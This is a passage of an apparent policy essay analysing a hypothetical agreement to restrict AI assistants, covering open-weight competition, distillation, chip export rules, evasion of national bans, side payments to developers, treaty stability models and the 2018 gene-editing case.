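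So far, free models don't seem to have shrunk the market for paid ones much. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3. It might have grown faster without them, and customers may need more than three months to switch. But many businesses evidently pay a great deal for models that are a few months ahead, even though AISI found open models much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

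A restriction agreement could shrink its members' lead over open-weight models. If a member withdrew its assistant and brought back the same model a year later, people might be able to download something better. The member would then have to train a new model before it could charge much, which would cost money and give inspectors a chance to notice. If open models kept improving, the temptation to defect would therefore weaken over time, but restraint would also add less safety.

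How much safety the agreement still provides depends on what its members fear. If they want to stop chatbots from manipulating lonely people, free chatbots leave most of the problem in place, and the safety value might well fall from 30 to 5. If they mainly fear future systems that are far better at deceiving people than today's, the agreement could keep most of its value as long as open developers can't build such systems.

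### Would open models keep improving?

Open developers may depend on the closed models they compete with, because they may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. If the leading companies withdrew their assistants, open developers would lose access to new outputs, and the capability available to anyone through published weights might stay roughly where it was. The companies in a restriction agreement would then face competition from open models that stays fixed instead of growing.

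Anthropic argued in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it had an obvious interest in saying this. In September it said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI linked some people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. There appears to be no independent estimate of how much distillation contributed.

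Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow the smaller updates between major releases, because developers use other models' outputs in the later stages of training. A new flagship model needs a large pretraining run, which depends on computing power. If he is right, open developers that lost access to closed models could still build new generations, though these might be less polished.

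Distillation may help more with conversation than with mathematics, because the later stages of training matter a great deal for an assistant and no program can check whether a reply comforted someone. But Chinese developers with popular chatbots can learn from their own users' conversations, and every open developer can learn from the others' published models.

Computing power probably limits these developers more. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu was already behind on GLM-5.5, which was due that month, and one source told Reuters that the rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that the time between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost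 all its overseas computing power.

Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expected the gap with US models to widen at first, but thought China's developers could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The minimum will therefore probably keep rising, though more slowly, even without closed models to copy.

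The slowdowns that US companies announced in November don't test this, because they leave existing assistants on sale. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Open developers can keep learning from the models Anthropic already sells. If all closed developers stopped advancing for six weeks and open ones continued at their current pace, a four-month lag would shrink to about two and a half months.

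### Who publishes weights, and who may stop

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's in August. Some US companies also publish weights, but often not for their best models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on the ECI. Two days later, it released GPT-5 without publishing its weights.

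*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that publishing weights speeds up academic research and stimulates the economy. Publishing weights can also win customers. A business that would never send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines, and a developer that trails the leaders can compete by offering a model that is cheaper and easier to adapt.

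Some of these companies are becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Its draft might also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for openness, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

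US companies have mostly lobbied against limits. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, though Amodei said he had never advocated a ban. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly left out open ones.

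DeepSeek published the most detailed limits in December 2026. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open model, and DeepSeek may publish their weights.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open model but fall short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse whether they cross its safety limits, reduce the risks, test them without safeguards and approve the release explicitly.
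- L3 models match or beat the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless it has documented an adequate margin of safety.

These levels depend on what other companies have built, so DeepSeek can publish more without special approval each time a rival releases a stronger open model. But if the leading closed developers stopped advancing, DeepSeek would eventually catch up with them, and its next model would fall under the strictest rule. The policy could then slow the rise in the minimum quality of free assistants when that would most help a restriction agreement. 程 lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that DeepSeek assesses, so a model unusually good at influencing people might fail the assessment even if it posed no cyber threat. DeepSeek would make that judgement itself, through a committee of at least seven people that includes its managers and product staff.

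## Countries that do not join

DeepSeek sets its own rules for releasing models, and a US ban on general-purpose assistants wouldn't bind it outside the United States. People could get around a national ban by using a service hosted abroad, usually through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Developers could move their work, servers or headquarters to a country with looser rules, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage. Foreign companies could take the customers that domestic ones had to give up.

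To stop people from using VPNs, a government needs help from the service itself, or from app stores and payment companies. Developers have much less reason to move abroad if the law covers everyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based. Such a law also keeps foreign developers out of the home market, but they can still sell in other countries, and only an agreement with those governments can close those markets.

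### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting that data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy within a day. It restored access on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used data, giving people a way to refuse, and starting to ask users their ages.

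OpenAI had no office in Italy, but EU law allowed a fine of up to 4% of the company's worldwide turnover, and other European regulators had begun looking into ChatGPT. Italy could therefore threaten OpenAI with losses far beyond the Italian market.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the suspension to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They followed more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They recorded whether each user produced anything on four working days before the suspension and four after it began, then compared the change in Italy with that in the other three countries.

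Italian users as a whole were about as productive without ChatGPT. Those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the economists treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down with its mistakes or distracting them.

Their earlier draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that programmers' chance of releasing a new version of their software fell by about half in the first two business days. But releases were rare, at about 2.4% of users a day. The fall appeared only among users who listed an organisation, and broader measures of output showed no clear change. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. These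 estimates are too far apart to show how much developers lost without an assistant in 2023, let alone how much they would lose now that coding agents do much more of the work.

The evidence that people looked for ways round the block is more consistent. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point index, than Kreitmeir and Raschky's model predicted from other EU countries, and they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, and they noted that many employers forbid such tools. But *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches returned to normal when the ban ended, which suggests that many people had wanted a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

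Italy suspended only ChatGPT, so programmers could still use Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology. A ban on every assistant would give people more reason to evade it. But a defector might earn little from users it couldn't advertise to or easily bill, so evasion through VPNs probably threatens an agreement's safety benefit more than its members' revenue.

### Claude's withdrawal from Chinese-owned companies

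A company can also itself cut off a country's customers. Anthropic already did not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. It later said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Zhipu responded almost immediately by offering Claude's customers free usage and a coding plan at about a seventh of the price of Claude's. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, and that resellers had helped provide access.

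Anthropic tried to keep Claude out but did not fully succeed. A developer that wanted customers in a country with a ban would presumably make the ban much easier to evade. Zhipu's offer also shows how quickly a local rival can try to replace a foreign product, though a mandate would at least stop local companies from doing this openly.

### How far a government can reach

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when a provider outside the EU runs the system but people inside the EU use its output. A US developer therefore can't avoid the Act by moving its servers to Singapore. But a fine is a serious threat only to a company that has assets in the EU or wants to keep selling there.

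Italy tried to apply its rules to a foreign AI developer in January 2025, when its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind DeepSeek how they handled Italians' data. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante disagreed and ordered them to stop processing the data. By then the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Removing an app keeps most new users away, but people who already have it can still use it, and the service's website still works.

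The United States has more influence over suppliers because it can restrict the chips they need. Under its November rule, an overseas data centre needs a licence to give more than a set amount of computing power to any company that is headquartered in China or another listed country, or whose ultimate parent is, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't escape the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their use changes.

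The rule may be open to challenge. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, that many chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, roughly what Google used to train PaLM in 2022. They could also run about 30 copies of Kimi K3. If each copy served 10,000 people, a company could have 300,000 users without a licence. The rule is therefore a much bigger obstacle to training a new frontier model than to running a modest assistant service.

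It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. Those systems exist to predict what people want. A government that wanted to use chip controls to support human-blind AI would have to reverse that exemption and find a way to allow technical models.

| Source of power | Assistant hosted abroad | Assistant on a user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
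| Rules on sales | Strong if the supplier has sales or assets to lose | Weak, since there may be no seller |
| Chips | Slows new models and large services | Almost none once people have the model and an ordinary computer |
| Cloud services | Can cut off a service that rents from a company the government can reach | None, except over sites that host the download |
| App stores | Removes the app but not the website | Little, since people can install the software another way |
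| Payments | Stops most subscriptions but not free use | None if the model is free |

These measures work best together. They are most effective against a large company that wants to make money openly, which is also the kind of company most likely to break a restriction agreement for profit.

A government can keep some power over a developer that moves abroad. Manus, a small start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. A larger company such as Anthropic would have far more trouble moving its data centres and thousands of staff.

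### Whether restraint would hand China the lead

Opponents of restraint say that if US developers hold back, China will take the lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument and opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on AI safety but would keep export controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American labs needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

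How well the argument applies depends on what the agreement forbids. If US companies stopped selling AI companions and tutors, Chinese companies might gain revenue and influence abroad, but they wouldn't directly gain an advantage in cyberattacks. If US companies couldn't build general models at all, they would also lose the models they use for cyber defence and research. The argument still partly applies to a limit on sales, because US companies would lose money they could have spent on computing power.

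The opposing view is that China and the United States each have their own reasons to limit AI that deals with people. China already restricts companion services, and a government that censors the news is unlikely to welcome a persuasive foreign chatbot. In the United States, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban AI companions for children. But neither government appears to have proposed a joint limit on human-facing AI, so the argument depends on what politicians in each country want domestically. They are mostly concerned about children, emotional dependence and political control, not about AI that learns to deceive its overseers.

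Chinese state media have objected less to slowing down than to the terms. When Amodei proposed pacing in September, China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, Tom's Hardware reported. The newspaper also described the plan as a response to Chinese competition, and Amodei had himself written that he wanted to widen the US lead. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (12 November 2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

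The US and Chinese governments have a formal channel for discussing AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks in September, and the next round was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China to AI.

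Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Inspectors could eventually use shared tests to check compliance with a restriction agreement, though nobody has announced such a plan.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Chinese state media as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump said during the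 same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The two governments can evidently agree on narrow issues on which neither wants an accident. Nothing they have announced would stop a company in either country from building or selling an assistant, and Trump's remark suggests that his administration would reject a treaty that would. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

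### How large a bloc would have to be

Suppose a bloc of countries agrees to a mandate and wants developers elsewhere to follow it. In an open market, each firm in the five-firm example earns 5 from technical work and 20 from assistants. If it accepts the restriction worldwide, it keeps only the 5. The bloc's share of the world market for both kinds of product is b.

If the bloc bars only the firm's assistants, the firm earns 5 + 20(1 − b) by staying outside, which is more than the 5 it earns by complying unless the bloc covers the whole world. Such a ban can protect the bloc's own market, but it can't make staying outside less profitable than complying.

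If the bloc bars everything the firm sells, including its technical products, the firm earns 25(1 − b) outside the bloc, and complying pays more once b passes 80%. More generally, if the firm could earn A from assistants worldwide and T from technical work, complying pays more when the bloc's share exceeds A/(A + T). Chip controls lower this threshold by reducing A.

| What the bloc does to an outside firm | Share needed if outsiders split the market (A = 20) | Share needed if the firm is the only outsider (A = 100) |
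|---|---|---|
| Bars its assistants | No share below 100% is enough | No share below 100% is enough |
| Bars all its products | 80% | 95% |
| Also cuts its assistant revenue by 70% through chip controls | 55% | 86% |
| Also cuts its assistant revenue by 90% through chip controls | 29% | 67% |

The United States and the EU produce a little over 40% of world output, and with China the total is about 60%. Output is only a crude guide to spending on AI, but by that measure a bloc of the United States and the EU would probably need very effective chip controls. If China joined, moderately effective controls might be enough, at least while several firms remained outside.

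The last firm outside is the hardest to persuade because every rival that joins leaves it more customers. It might join sooner if it valued the safety that its joining would complete. If that safety were worth 30 to the firm, as in the original example, complying would be worth 35, and the share needed without chip controls would fall from 95% to 67%.

A country with no leading developer would lose no assistant profits by joining, but its people would have to give up AI tutors and companions. If they mostly used free models on their own computers, the country would lose little by staying outside unless the bloc threatened its trade or offered to pay it to join.

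Chip controls may also weaken the longer a bloc relies on them. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up, a bloc without China would need a much larger share of the market to make staying outside expensive.

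## Paying developers and states to stay restricted

A bloc that can make it expensive to stay outside a restriction agreement can also pay firms and countries to join. Both approaches aim to make the agreement incentive compatible, meaning that each party does better by complying than by breaking it. A payment could persuade a firm to comply if it values safety but would not give up the assistant market for safety alone.

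### How much five firms would need

Suppose each firm in the five-firm example values the safety that full restraint brings at 15 a year instead of 30. Each firm then gets 20 a year if all five hold back and 25 if all five serve the market, so it needs a payment of at least 5 a year to prefer that all five hold back.

That payment wouldn't stop the firm from defecting alone. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, its rivals respond after a year, and a funder pays at the end of each year in which nobody has caught it defecting. A lone defector gets 105 in the first year, no payment, and 25 in every later year. That is worth as much as a steady income of

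0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 25 = 33 a year.

A firm that stays gets only 20, so it needs another 13. Together, five firms would need 65 a year to stay out of a market worth 100.

| Value of safety to each firm | Total payments if rivals respond after one year | Total payments if rivals respond after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 29 |
| 15 | 65 | 112 |
| 0 | 140 | 196 |

The total can exceed the value of the market because each of the five firms could have the whole market to itself for a while, and the funder has to pay all of them enough to give up that chance. With a two-year lag, a defector also collects one payment before anyone notices. Inspectors who cut the lag from two years to one would save the funder 47 a year when safety is worth 15.

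A deposit could save money too. If each firm deposited 80 at the start, earned interest on it and lost it by defecting, a payment of 5 a year would be enough with a one-year lag. The total would fall from 65 to 25. But a restrained firm would take eight years to earn 80 from its technical work and the payment together, and a firm that doubted the inspectors' judgement might refuse to risk that much.

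### Who would pay

The firms couldn't fund the payments themselves, because their technical work earns only 25 a year in total. Also, private payments to stay out of a market would probably be illegal in the United States.

In two American buyouts, the businesses that stayed in the industry paid most of the cost. In 2004 Congress ended the quotas that limited tobacco growing and gave quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, collected from tobacco manufacturers and importers. In 2003 a $46 million programme bought out 91 trawlers on the Pacific coast, and the remaining boats had to repay about $36 million of that through a fee on their catch. A restriction agreement would leave nobody in the assistant market to charge, so taxpayers would have to pay, and many of them would also lose their assistants.

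OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. Payments at 65% of that, as in the example, would come to about $70 billion a year. This probably overstates what the firms would lose now, because some of the revenue comes from technical work and the firms would avoid the cost of serving customers. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, so a funder could argue that it had no profit to replace. But its investors paid for the profits they expect later and would want compensation for those.

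The size of the payments would depend heavily on the base year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about 15 times its 2025 revenue. If officials announced a future base year, every developer would have a reason to expand its assistant business before then.

### Large firms and newcomers

Payments large enough to prevent defection would go mainly to the biggest assistant company. In the earlier case of unequal firms, one would win 60 of the 100 and the other four would win 10 each. With safety worth 15 and a one-year lag, the large firm needs 49 a year and each small one needs 4. The total is still 65, but the large firm gets three-quarters of it. Voters might reasonably object to giving most of the money to the company that had done the most to create the market they wanted to close.

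Firms could also threaten to build assistants just to collect the payments. Suppose a sixth firm has no technical business and doesn't care about safety, but could capture the whole market if it defected alone. It would need 25 a year to stay out. The original five would need only 10 each, since they would have to share an open market with another rival, but the total would rise to 75. Each further newcomer of this kind would add 10, and four of them would push the total above the value of the market.

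Fishing authorities have had this problem. In the 1990s the US government spent about $24 million to buy out 79 boats that caught cod and similar fish off New England. Federal auditors reported in 2000 that 62 boats with previously unused permits had begun fishing there after the buyout.

A UN carbon-credit scheme had a worse version of this problem. Factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms when they make a common refrigerant. The credits were worth so much more than it cost to destroy the gas that some factories seem to have produced extra gas to destroy. Countries' reports of HFC-23 emissions still don't match estimates from atmospheric monitoring, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). A funder that relied on developers' own reports could likewise pay for restraint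 that never happened.

Governments could limit payments to firms that had sold assistants before a date already past, so that newcomers could not claim them. The tobacco buyout similarly paid only people with a stake in existing quotas, but it let them keep growing tobacco. The number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007, while the harvest dropped at first and then largely recovered as the remaining farms expanded. Payments to developers would therefore need to come with a ban on selling assistants that covered both newcomers and the firms that were paid. Once the ban was in force, governments would need the payments more to persuade developers not to fight the law than to deter defection.

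### Paying with orders, profits or science

A government could promise to buy technical results instead of paying developers to do nothing. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers expanded supply, and more than 150 million children had received a vaccine by 2020. However, companies were developing these vaccines before the promise.

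Guaranteed purchases wouldn't by themselves discourage defection, because a firm could sell battery designs to the government and assistants to everyone else. The government would have to refuse to buy from any firm that sold assistants. Developers also respond to the profit on an order, not its full price. At a profit margin of 20%, the government would have to spend 65 a year at each firm, or 325 across all five, to give each a profit of 13. Spending that much makes sense only if the government wanted most of the results anyway.

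*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI firms promise to donate a large part of any profits that only an economically transformative breakthrough could bring. Firms would have to promise this before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, while they still expect to give up little. The donations would reduce the reward for reaching the breakthrough first, and some of the money could compensate firms that held back.

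In the five-firm example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 would normally defect if safety were worth 30. If it had to donate 37.5% of its profits above 25 a year, its first-year gain from defecting would fall from 105 to 75, just low enough for it to stay. If safety were worth only 15, no such donation would work, because the firms would still prefer an open market to restraint.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether competing firms would sign a windfall clause. It finds that firms gain by joining in a wide range of cases, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw even after learning each other's capabilities. But as in other race models, the firms are competing to build transformative AI. A developer that breaks a restriction by selling an AI tutor might never earn a windfall, so it would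 have nothing to donate.

States that aren't trying to build advanced AI might want access to it more than money. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract signatories with a joint research laboratory or a share of AI resources and technology. It cites Dennis and others, who suggest that leading states might also want to share AI because they could gain customers abroad. A restriction agreement would weaken that motive, since leading states could share only technical AI and would have to stop selling their most popular products.

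Shared science gives countries a reason to stay only if members can withhold it from those that leave. If members publish the structure of a new catalyst, a country that has left can use it too. Members could instead run a drug-design model on their own computers and cut off any country that leaves, but this would delay treatments for patients who had no part in the decision. Governments would face strong pressure to restore access.

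Sharing the technology itself carries a further risk. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and can receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency now aims to raise about €90 million a year for this help, which includes uses in medicine and farming. Almost every country has joined the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, but many members also had allies to protect them or did not want a bomb.

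Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, partly because the training and equipment served both purposes. A country could similarly use chips it received for chemistry to train a general-purpose assistant. Sharing a model's results would be less risky for members than sharing its weights or the chips to run it.

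### Why large treaties are often shallow

No outside authority can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty, so members have to prefer keeping it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to examine such treaties and found that when many countries share a resource, the treaties do little to improve on what the countries would do without them.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Restraint costs a country 7 a year and benefits every country, including itself, by 2. Each country would gain 193 a year if all 100 held back, but only four would sign.

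Four members get 8 − 7 = 1 each. If one leaves, the other three would get 6 − 7 = −1 each, so they stop too and the country that left gets 0. Each member is therefore better off staying. If a fifth country joins, each member gets 3. Any one of them could get 8 by leaving, because the other four would carry on, so the treaty shrinks back to four.

If the benefit to each country were only 0.08, restraint would be worthwhile only with at least 88 members. A treaty with 88 members could hold because it would collapse if any of them left, but even restraint by all 100 countries would gain each country only 1. In this model, countries can sustain a large treaty only when it achieves little.

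Agreements among only a few countries can do much better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had just four parties, as a success. Under the 1911 agreement, Canada and Japan stopped hunting seals at sea, and the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. The skins were valuable, so the restraint funded the payments.

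Other economists dispute how general Barrett's result is. Karp and Simon (2012) argue that it depends on the particular equations in earlier models, and identify conditions under which many countries join even though the potential gains are large. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a small group can grow if members cooperate only partly. Their model has a trade-off between narrow, deep, lasting agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

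For now, a restriction agreement might need only a few members, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. A worldwide ban on AI companions for children might attract far more countries, but many would probably have restricted such products anyway.

### Adding trade penalties

In later work, Barrett showed that trade penalties can make a large treaty stable. Suppose each country in the simplified version gains 0.1 a year from trading with each of the others, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. When 75 countries have joined, the next one gains 7.5 in trade with members and loses 2.4 in trade with the remaining outsiders. The net gain of 5.1 slightly exceeds the 5 it gives up by holding back, so it joins, and the rest follow. With only 74 members, the net gain would be 4.9, so the next country would stay out.

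A treaty can deal with this threshold by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It also banned members from trading the chemicals with non-members. The ban cost members little because they already made most of the world's supply.

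Members of the Montreal Protocol added payments to its trade limits. Rich countries finance the Multilateral Fund, which has helped developing countries meet their obligations since 1991. China joined that year and India in 1992, after both had pressed for financial help. The protocol now has 198 parties, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press. Because the trade limits and payments overlapped, the membership figures can't show how much each contributed.

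The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund has granted $4.5 billion to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, or about $425,000 per project. The projects were cheap because a factory that switched chemicals could keep selling refrigerators, so the fund only had to cover the extra cost of switching. Replacing the profits of a closed business would cost far more. The estimate of $70 billion a year for assistants is more than 15 times what the fund has granted in total.

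Payments and penalties can also reduce the need for each other. Without payments, a bloc that bars all of an outside firm's products needs 80% of the world market before the firm does better by complying. If the bloc also offers the firm 5 a year, the threshold falls to 60%, where the firm gets 10 a year whether or not it complies.

### When funders don't keep their word

In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries gave it $3.6 billion. According to Americas Quarterly, that was half the revenue it expected to lose. From 2010, donors could pay into a UN trust fund that promised refunds if Ecuador drilled (Ramón Sánchez, *The Yasuní‑ITT Initiative*, 2025).

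By August 2013 donors had pledged $336 million but delivered only $13.3 million, ZME Science reported. The United States, China and Japan gave nothing, according to PBS. President Rafael Correa cancelled the plan that month.

Ecuador's conduct had discouraged donors. In *Ecuador’s Yasuní-ITT Initiative*, Martin and Scholz describe how Correa openly prepared to drill for oil while asking donors to pay Ecuador not to. Germany, an early supporter, withdrew in 2010. Its development minister told the press, "we don't make payments for doing nothing". He feared that other oil producers would demand the same deal, preferred to pay for forest protection, and saw no guarantee that the oil would stay in the ground.

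A developer would have a similar problem. Funders would doubt its promise to forgo assistants if it kept one ready to launch, but if it dismantled its assistant business, it would lose much of its power to make them keep paying.

In a 2023 referendum, 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to leave the oil in the ground without compensation, and in March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered the government to comply. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that production still averaged 1.2 million barrels a month in 2025. At about $61 a barrel, the price Ecuador used to calculate its request, the money donors had delivered was less than a week's revenue from that oil.

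Climate funders have also paid less than they promised. Countries pledged $9.3 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 but had paid only $7.2 billion when they met to renew it in 2019, according to Postimees' *Doonorid lubasid ÜRO kliimafondi 9,8 miljardit dollarit*. The United States had promised $3 billion and paid $1 billion before Donald Trump's government stopped contributing.

Even the Montreal Protocol's fund faces a shortfall. KT Press put its needs for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, but members agreed on $695 million in November 2026. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, only $360 million of that is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier years.

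A shortfall like the Green Climate Fund's could end a restriction agreement. If a funder promised each firm 13 a year and delivered 77% of it, the firm would get 10, too little to keep it from defecting. The funder would have to promise about 17 to deliver 13, and a firm that expected a future government to cancel the payments would want even more.

A government could reassure the firms by putting all the money in a fund at the start. To pay out 65 a year indefinitely at a 4% return, the fund would need 1,625, more than 16 times the yearly value of the market. If the payments were $70 billion a year, as roughly estimated, the fund would need $1.75 trillion, close to the price of buying Anthropic.

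## The gene-editing moratorium and the births of 2018

No worldwide treaty barred scientists from making gene-edited babies, and nobody paid them to refrain, but almost all of them did. In 2018, a researcher in China made them. The aftermath is a test of whether restraint can survive a defection without a treaty or payments.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became realistic after 2012, when researchers turned CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Doctors now use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease by editing patients' blood cells, but those patients don't pass the edits to their children.

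### The 2015 summit

In December 2015, science academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington. The closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It encouraged laboratory research in the meantime.

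The statement from the 2015 International Summit on Human Gene Editing left enforcement to national governments. It asked the academies to set up an international forum to give advice and coordinate rules, but gave nobody the job of checking what fertility clinics did. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty, forbids heritable changes to the genome, but only about 30 European countries have joined it, and China, the United States and Britain are not among them.

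### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV. He edited CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of the virus use to enter cells. People who inherit two disabled copies of this gene rarely catch HIV.

He recruited eight couples through a support group for people with HIV. In each couple, the man had the virus and the woman didn't. One couple later dropped out. The children didn't need edited genes to avoid catching HIV from their fathers, because clinics can already wash the virus from sperm. At best, the edit would protect them from infection later in life, which people can avoid in other ways.

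Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. He had also arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from this kind of fertility treatment.

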